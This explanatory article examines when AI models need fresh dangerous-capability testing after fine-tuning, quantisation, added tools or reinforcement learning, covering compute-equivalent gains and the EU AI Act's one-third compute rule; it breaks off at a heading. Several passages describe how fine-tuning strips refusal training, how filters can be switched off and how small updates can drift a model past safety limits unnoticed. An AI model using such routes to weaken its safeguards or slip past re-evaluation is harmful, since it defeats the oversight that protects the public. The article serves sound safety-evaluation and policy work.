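# Re-testing AI models after fine-tuning and other post-training changes: thresholds for re-evaluation and the limits of measurement

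## What happens to a model after training, and why old test results may stop applying

Re-verification of an AI model means repeating enough of its safety evaluation after a modification to know whether the earlier conclusion still holds. Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they do much of this testing shortly before release. Afterward, the developer trains the model further, customers adapt it to their own work, and the companies that run it compress it to save money. Each new version differs from the one tested, but a full round of tests takes too much time and money to repeat for every version. Deciding which changes call for new tests requires knowing what kinds of change there are and exactly what the old tests established.

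### How a model is made and then changed

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

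Post-training improves the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

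Post-training can have large effects even when it uses little computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, gives figures for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built on GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3. Yet human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Reinforcement learning can improve ability as well as polish. During such training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Developers also do more post-training now. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a move from fairly simple instruction tuning to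 pipelines with many stages. A test result describes one snapshot, a fixed version of the model from some point in that pipeline.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. A network's original weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The original file stays intact, but the model behaves differently with the adapter attached, and its owner can attach or detach the adapter at will. Türkoğlu reports that a variant of LoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights, made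 it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of memory.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples, so even a small data set may change a model a lot. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. Quantisation rounds a model's weights, without further training, so that each takes up fewer bits. A 65-billion-parameter model needs 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 33 at four. This changes almost every weight, but only slightly.

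All these methods alter the weights, LoRA by adding to them. Prompts, tools and extra computation at run time do not. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Changes that leave the weights alone can matter just as much. PaLM, a large Google model, solved 17.9 per cent of a set of school maths problems with ordinary prompts and 56.9 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. In another experiment that Türkoğlu describes, a question-answering system with access to a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 70 per cent of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4 per cent of those about the leaders of 2018. Swapping the copy changed the answers without any retraining. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers,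 or add "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, keep notes and operate other programs.

The usual terminology distinguishes a model from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to models such as GPT-5. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, but they add that there is no agreed boundary.

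### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do at its best. Testers try to bring it out with good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra fine-tuning, a process called elicitation. Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a model choosing between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a model that can do the sums may still choose badly because it is too cautious or too drawn to risk. Standard test theory puts the chance of success on a task at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness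 of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks inside a band and drops on both sides. Refusal plausibly has this shape too, since a model that refuses too little helps criminals and one that refuses too much turns away a nurse with a question about drug doses. When the researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

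A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards overlap with propensities. Refusal training, for example, works by giving the model a propensity to refuse. That propensity is stored in the weights, so further training can disturb it. Another safeguard is a filter that scans the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Fine-tuning the model does not remove the filter, but whoever runs the server can switch it off.

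Larch is an invented model. Its developer tested its ability to troubleshoot virology laboratory work, getting around refusals so that the score would reflect ability, and Larch scored 38 per cent. In ordinary use, Larch refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests, and a filter stops 90 per cent of the harmful answers it gives. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 30 get an answer and three of those answers reach the user. Each change below starts from the tested version.

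| Version of Larch | Virology score | Harmful requests refused | Harmful answers blocked by filter | Harmful answers reaching users, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 38% | 97% | 90% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on biology papers | 46% | 97% | 90% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on customer-service chats | 38% | 60% | 90% | 40 |
| Same weights, filter switched off | 38% | 97% | 0% | 30 |
| Same weights, plus a search engine and a code runner | 52% | 97% | 90% | 3 |

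After the customer-service training, Larch is no better at virology, but thirteen times as many harmful answers reach users. After the biology training, the number stays at three, but those answers are more useful to someone with bad intentions. An evaluator who re-ran only the virology test would see no difference between the original, the customer-service version and the version without a filter.

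In practice, one round of training can change several things at once. Türkoğlu mentions a case where training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation scores and left its results on a knowledge test almost unchanged, but also notes that preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some language tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models behave when dangerous tools are within reach, found little connection between general capability and safety. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, showed much less harmful propensity than most of the models that ranked above it for general ability. This is a good reason to measure capability and safety separately, but because the comparison is between different models, it is weaker evidence about how fine-tuning a single model affects both.

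### What a dangerous-capability evaluation concludes

A dangerous-capability evaluation typically ends in a statement such as "this model is below level X". To set that level, a developer describes the ability at which severe harm becomes plausible and ties it to something a test can measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes such a procedure, which maps each capability threshold to a score on a suite of tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that most developers' published safety policies compare test results with thresholds in this way.

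A test result applies only to one set of weights, with the tools, prompts and computing budget that the testers tried. Even then, Bengio and colleagues warn that results from before release do not reliably predict risk in actual use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of such evaluations as "not fully mature". These doubts also apply to a modified model, and the modification adds further uncertainty.

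The most obvious way a modification can undo the conclusion is by making the model better at the dangerous task. New tools can have the same effect without any training, as they did for Larch. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers takes account of this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it makes developers examine a model's "affordances", roughly what the model has access to and can act on, as well as its capabilities and propensities.

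Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If the original testers properly bypassed those refusals, losing them does not invalidate a finding that the model is "below level X", even if the model now does more harm in ordinary use. If they did not, the model scored low partly because it declined to answer, and fine-tuning that weakens refusals will raise the score without teaching the model anything.

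If a model is above the capability threshold, the case for releasing it has to rest on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. These details may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite is under way. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Once a developer has conceded that much, a loss of refusals that would hardly matter in a weak model becomes a reason to test again, because it weakens the safeguards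 that the release depends on.

### Is the model dangerous, or has it changed?

Level X is an absolute threshold, used to judge whether the model is dangerous. A capability-change threshold is used to judge whether the model has changed enough since the last fully evaluated version that someone should check for danger again. Crossing it does not by itself show that the model is dangerous, since a model that was very bad at virology may gain 20 points and still be bad at it. If a quick comparison shows little change, the full evaluation can wait.

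The change threshold d can be no larger than L − S, the margin between the absolute limit L and the reference version's score S. A modified model that stays under the threshold scores less than S + d, so the old conclusion carries over without new tests only if S + d does not exceed L.

Suppose the limit is 50. Larch, at 38, has a margin of 12, and a second invented model, Alder, at 48, has a margin of 2. A regulator sets the same change threshold of five points for all models. Fine-tuning then raises both scores by four points, which doesn't trigger a new evaluation. Skipping the tests does no harm in Larch's case, because its score of 42 is still under the limit, but Alder is now over the limit at 52.

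In theory, a change threshold that shrinks with the margin would fix this, but the tests are too imprecise for that to work in practice. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, gives other models' scores on two virology and pathogen tests with margins of error of roughly seven to nine points either way. Tests that imprecise cannot show whether a two-point gap has closed. It is therefore sensible to re-test a model like Alder after any change that might matter, or to treat it as already over the limit.

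Small changes also add up. If Larch gains four points in each of four updates, it ends at 54, even though no single update reaches the five-point threshold. Testers who compare each version only with the one before it will miss this drift. They would detect it at the second update, when the total gain is eight points, if they compared each version with the reference version.

### Who makes the changes

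Three kinds of actor modify models, and the developer is the best placed of them to notice the effects of its changes. It has the weights, the old test results and the staff who ran the tests, and it can compare any new version with the reference version before anyone outside uses it. It also changes its models often, because repeated fine-tuning keeps a product up to date without the cost of a new pre-training run.

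A downstream modifier adapts another developer's model, either by downloading its published weights or by using the developer's fine-tuning service. Heim and Koessler note that a single pre-trained model is fine-tuned many times, often by downstream modifiers. A modifier knows its own training data, but it may not have access to the original tests or know how close the reference version was to the limit. Published weights add further risk because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their safeguards are easier to remove, people can use them where nobody is monitoring, and the developer cannot recall them.

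A hosting company runs a model on its own servers for paying users. Even if it never trains a model, it can choose the numerical precision, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the filters, and how much computation each answer gets. It can change any of these overnight without renaming the product.

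## How much capability a modification can add

Fine-tuning on biology papers raised Larch's virology score by eight points. Whether that is a large gain depends on the test. Eight points might separate two generations of models on one benchmark, while a slightly better prompt might raise the score as much on another. Evaluators need a common unit to compare modifications.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the improvement from a modification in terms of training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on most tasks, so an improvement usually corresponds to some amount of extra training. The compute-equivalent gain of a modification is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

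### Calculating the gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the modification.
2. Measure its performance with the modification, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unmodified model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Ideally, all the models belong to one family, and their developer balanced model size against the amount of training data to get the best performance from the available compute. Otherwise, part of the difference between two models reflects how well each was trained.

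The third step is the hard one, because nobody will train a huge model just to find out what a fine-tune was worth. Instead, evaluators can test several unmodified models of different sizes, fit a curve to the scores and read C′ off the curve. The simplest curve assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. The gain is then

C′/C = 10^((p* − p)/b)

Suppose Larch's developer has tested smaller models from the same family and found that the virology score rises 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. A fine-tune that adds 4 points has a gain of 10^(4/8), or about 3.2. If a second fine-tune adds another 4 points, the two gains multiply, for a total gain of 10. The search engine and code runner, which added 14 points, have a gain of about 56 without any training.

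Davidson and colleagues suspected that several improvements aimed at the same task would together give much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

When there are too few models to fit a curve, comparing two can still give a lower bound on the gain from a modification. Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and maths. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train and Toolformer's base model took 1.5 × 10^22, so the tools were worth at least a twentyfold increase in training compute on those tests.

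### Gains and costs in 2023

Davidson and colleagues used published results for a range of techniques to estimate the gain from each one and work out how much compute it required. They ran no experiments themselves. The table gives examples of each type of technique.

| Type of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
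|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools | WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
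| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Minerva, fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Better training data | A small model trained on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The paper cites an estimate of around $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. A fine-tune at 0.01 per cent of that would cost $5,000, which is affordable for many people who could never pay to train such a model. Prompting and scaffolding cost nothing up front but make each answer more expensive. The added expense is large for a company with millions of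 users but very small for one person with a single harmful project.

The paper therefore recommends that developers treat a measured capability as a lower bound and leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures before the model reaches a dangerous level. The formula gives an idea of how large the buffer should be. At 8 points per tenfold increase, Larch's margin of 12 points leaves room for about a 32-fold gain. If Alder's scores follow the same curve, its margin of 2 points leaves room for only a 1.8-fold gain, which nearly any technique in the table would use up.

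These estimates date from the early days of post-training, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. A model already trained to reason step by step presumably gains less from being prompted to do so.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gain. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and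 maths tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors.

Some of that gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its "extended thinking" mode, and found that training and extra thinking time contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of roughly 3. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Anthropic's description makes this plausible but does not confirm it. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much text, so the gain attributed to training still includes the effect of some extra computation per answer.

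Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also treat run-time compute as a substitute for training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal on each answer usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

They found a much smaller gain from fine-tuning. It improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain for less than 20 per cent comes from science and maths tests, where reasoning training helps most. The model families plotted in the paper are older ones that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or do maths, and the paper distinguishes large effects on narrow tasks from small effects on general capability. The 2 per cent figure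 is therefore a poor guide to what modern reinforcement learning can do in a domain that it targets.

Published figures for how much compute reinforcement learning takes are incomplete. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large improvement in competition maths took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts at 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute. According to the same paper, reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. These growth rates don't show reinforcement learning's share of total compute unless the starting point is known.

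A more recent and more detailed example is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model, Pro, from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, at a cost of $2.6 million. It raised the smaller model, Flash, from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Xiaomi charts 30 training steps for Pro, each on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens (small pieces of text), which add up to about 0.3 per cent of the 30 trillion tokens in its pre-training. This percentage understates the run's share of compute, because only 43.5 per cent of the spending went on updating the weights. Most of the rest went on generating the model's attempts, and 12.7 per cent went on grading them. If training on a token takes roughly the same compute in both stages, the whole run used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

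The share also depends on what people count. *Thomson* (2026) uses the European Union's method to report a total of 4.6 × 10^23 operations of training compute for its larger model. For each stage of reinforcement learning, the developer also counted 32 chips used only to run the model that graded the answers. A company that left those chips out would report a smaller figure for the same training.

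The two Xiaomi models also show how weak a lower bound can be. After reinforcement learning, Flash scored higher than Pro had scored before it. Pro took an estimated 1.75 times as much pre-training compute as Flash, based on multiplying each model's parameters used per token by its number of pre-training tokens. So the gain for Flash is at least 1.75. The true gain may be much larger, but finding it would require a reliable curve for DeepSWE scores, and two models are not enough to draw one.

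*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a training compute budget should go to reinforcement learning. It uses chess because the researchers could train many small models and check every move. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. At small budgets, a weak starting model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, while at larger budgets more pre-training brought diminishing returns. The percentages probably don't transfer from tiny chess models to a commercial chatbot, but the rising share is consistent with the growth in reinforcement learning at OpenAI and xAI.

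The chess experiments also show that the same reinforcement learning can improve a better base model more. Over the range that Shen and colleagues studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly fixed amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models with more pre-training. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. An estimate of how much a fine-tuning recipe added to last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's model.

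*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes performance as an S-shaped curve that rises with training compute towards a ceiling, which depends on the training method. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the paper closely predicted the later results from the early part of the curve. A developer who could make such predictions for a dangerous skill would have some warning before a model in training reached a threshold.

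Broader trends are consistent with post-training now contributing a lot to capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its general index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that this change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing alone cannot show how much of the acceleration reinforcement learning caused. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

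### Where the measure breaks down

The estimated gain is sensitive to errors in the curve used to calculate it. Larch's biology fine-tune added 8 points. If the slope is 8 points per tenfold increase, the gain is a factor of 10. If the slope is 6, the gain is about 22, and if it is 4, the gain is 100. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the scores. If the slope is 8 but the true improvement could be anywhere from 1 to 15 points, the gain could be anywhere from 1.3 to 75.

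Published estimates vary widely. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from step-by-step prompting at about 9 on several tests, using Google's PaLM models. With another model family, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. The tasks in the second set were mostly less mathematical, and Google had undertrained the largest PaLM model for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. On an eighth test, the second family's larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the curve sloped downwards and gave a gain of 0.05. That number is meaningless, because the technique improved the larger model's score on the same test by more than 10 points.

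Gains also differ widely between benchmarks, even for the same modification. Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text, had an estimated gain of 1,700 on competition maths but only 5 on both simpler word problems and multiple-choice science questions. When Minerva also answered each competition problem many times and submitted the most common answer, the estimated gain rose to 1.2 million. The paper rightly describes some of these figures as implausible. If extra training compute barely improves a score, almost any improvement will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The same problem arises near a test's maximum score, where the curve flattens because few points are left to gain.

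Selection also inflates reported gains, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. The training may even have optimised for the score being reported. InstructGPT's gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions was measured by human preferences, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. It showed no gain on many standard language tests.

The measured gain also depends on how testers score the benchmark. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily improved the chance that a model would solve a puzzle on its first attempt. But for all except the smallest models, it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The gain would be large by the first measure and close to 1 by the second. Which measure matters for safety depends on whether a malicious user can recognise the right answer among the 16. Someone attacking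 a computer can often try them all, while someone growing a virus may need weeks to test each one.

The gain from some modifications can't be expressed as an amount of training compute. With scaffolding, a model can do tasks that a bare model cannot do at any size, so C′, the training compute needed to produce the same result without the modification, is undefined.

Careful experiments would remove some of these problems. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without particular improvements to the training algorithm, and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. But the study distinguishes improvements that work at all sizes from those whose benefit depends on scale, so a gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

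A single gain figure, even a perfectly estimated one, would be a poor summary of a narrow change. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on factual questions but 1, meaning no improvement, on translation. If Larch's biology fine-tune has a gain of 10 in virology and 1 in everything else, its average over a broad set of tests will be close to 1 and will hide the one number that matters, the gain in virology. A safety evaluator would need a separate gain and curve for each dangerous domain. Only the developer is likely to have the family of smaller models needed to draw those curves. A downstream modifier who downloaded a single set of weights could measure p and p*, but would have to guess C′.

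### Are skills harder to add than to remove?

Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assert that adding new skills or knowledge to a model is "much harder" than removing it. They conclude that predictions of how much a modification changes a model, when based on the amount of compute or data, should also consider whether the modification is meant to add or remove abilities. They cite no evidence that adding is harder, though the claim has some intuitive appeal. A careless change to the weights is more likely to disturb a model's abilities than to improve them. Quantisation, which they expect to worsen performance in most cases, needs no data and hardly any compute, while adding a skill requires finding suitable examples or building tasks for the model to practise on.

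The evidence on general ability mostly supports them. Pistillo and Villalobos say it is widely accepted that fine-tuning does not usually increase general capabilities significantly. In Epoch AI's comparison, reasoning models did better than their predecessors on most benchmarks but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth. They improved little at creative writing, for instance, or at guessing a photograph's location.

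Fine-tuning can greatly improve narrow skills. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, language models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions to check them, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on those that worked. The fine-tuning took about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute and had a gain of more than 22. In a related test, a small model improved from 7.5 to 38.2 per cent when it trained on checked solutions, but only to 21.5 per cent when it trained on unchecked ones. Adding a skill is apparently not very hard when a machine can check the answers. Some of the improvement may be ability that the model already had and the training only brought out, but either way the model programs better for its users.

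Computer hacking is a dangerous skill of this kind, since a program can check whether an attack worked. Only 4 per cent of the reinforcement-learning tasks for *MiMo-V2.6* were about cybersecurity, or some 63 of the 1,568 tasks in each step, while 68 per cent were about coding. Xiaomi nevertheless reports that scores on its in-house cybersecurity test rose during the training. The finished Pro model scored 80.2 on that test, compared with 0 for its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the new model scored 47.9 and the old one 16.6. The difference between the generations cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the final models also went through a further stage of distillation, among other changes. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from the cybersecurity tasks and how much from ordinary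 coding tasks.

Biology is probably harder to teach in this way, because no program can quickly confirm that a laboratory procedure works. Someone modifying a model would have to rely on expert examples, scientific papers or a stronger model's answers. Minerva's training on papers produced large gains in maths, but it took about 10 per cent of PaLM's original compute, far more than the programming experiment.

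The claimed asymmetry also treats two kinds of removal as one. Lowering a model's scores is so easy that developers do it by accident, but permanently deleting one chosen skill while leaving everything else intact is much harder. The Joint Research Centre's general rule is therefore a weak basis for exempting small modifications from new tests, especially in domains such as hacking, where a modifier can grade the model's answers automatically.

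## Triggers set on compute and elapsed time

A rule for re-testing has to work before anyone knows what a modification did, because the tests are how they find out. The simplest trigger is something the modifier can record in advance, such as the compute spent on the change or the time since the last full evaluation. But these measures may not track danger. A fine-tune that uses 0.01 per cent of the original training compute can have a compute-equivalent gain above ten, meaning that it improves performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would.

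### The one-third rule

The most prominent trigger of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under the Act, fine-tuning an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who fine-tunes it becomes a provider.

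The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

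For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fine-tune that uses 1 per cent of the original training compute takes 3 × 10^23 operations. This is about 1/33 of the threshold of 10^25 operations.

The Commission made the threshold relative because modifying a larger model takes more compute. For a typical large language model, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If P stays the same, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A modifier training all its weights would need more than 4 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold, which is closer to a second pre-training run than to what most people mean by fine-tuning.

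Sometimes the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a fixed figure, which depends on the original model's legal class:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These figures are usually stricter than the ordinary rule. In the example, a modifier who knows the original compute can use 10^25 operations, while one who doesn't can use only a third as much. For an ordinary model that took 6 × 10^24 operations, not knowing the original compute lowers the threshold by a factor of 60. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the original compute, or at least try to estimate it.

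Crossing the threshold leads to new safety tests only if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties, including evaluation. For other models, the new provider mainly has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of that data.

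The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It shifts responsibility because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is a demanding expectation because they include nearly every existing fine-tune.

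### The developer's own updates

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the model. The European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider does afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model. It reasons that developers distil, quantise and merge their models iteratively, so there is no clear point at which one model ends and the next begins.

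Under the draft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer's modification would have produced a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is 0.01 per cent of the original compute for the model in the example, so almost any serious update would have counted as a new model. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that under the final text, the original provider's later work never counts as a new model.

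A provider of a systemic-risk model must still assess the model's risks continuously throughout its lifecycle, with more thorough work "at regular intervals and before key decisions". The guidelines set no amount of compute or number of months for this duty. The EU's separate code of practice covers the details.

One compute threshold does apply to the developer, at 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning counts towards it, so developers just below it have to keep track of their total. If a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train and its developer uses another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold, and the developer has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If a model starts above the threshold, no further compute threshold applies, however much training its developer adds.

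When a customer uses a developer's fine-tuning service, it can be unclear which of them is modifying the model, because the customer supplies the data but the developer usually keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Has the rule changed in 2026?

There is no sign of a revision to the guidelines up to May 2026, and later evidence does not clearly point to one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. In May, the official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no text later than July 2025. A legal update from July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is most likely an error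 for 18 July 2025, when the original came out. The update describes the same 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and mentions no change to the treatment of modifications.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also published a newer set of questions and answers. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility may shift with both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system. Factors other than compute could therefore count.

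The 10^25 threshold is more likely to move. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would raise the fallback figure for systemic-risk models, which the Commission defines as a third of the threshold, but would not change the ordinary one-third rule.

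### The case for counting compute

The best argument for a compute trigger is that a company can apply it before doing anything risky, whereas it can't test a model until the model exists. Heim and Koessler point out that developers plan large training runs carefully because of the cost, so they can estimate the compute and put precautions in place before training begins.

Compute is also simple to calculate and fairly easy for outsiders to check. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because using less of it with the same methods generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

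Finally, the amount of compute a modifier uses reflects how much money it has. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips. At that price, only a modifier with millions of dollars to spend would exceed the threshold in the worked example, and such a modifier can presumably afford some testing.

Compute is still not a good measure of risk. According to Heim and Koessler, compute predicts a model's training loss (its error in predicting text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but the correlation is imperfect at every step. They therefore want regulators to use compute only to select models for closer examination. Capability tests should then determine which protective measures a model needs.

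### Should fine-tuning count at all?

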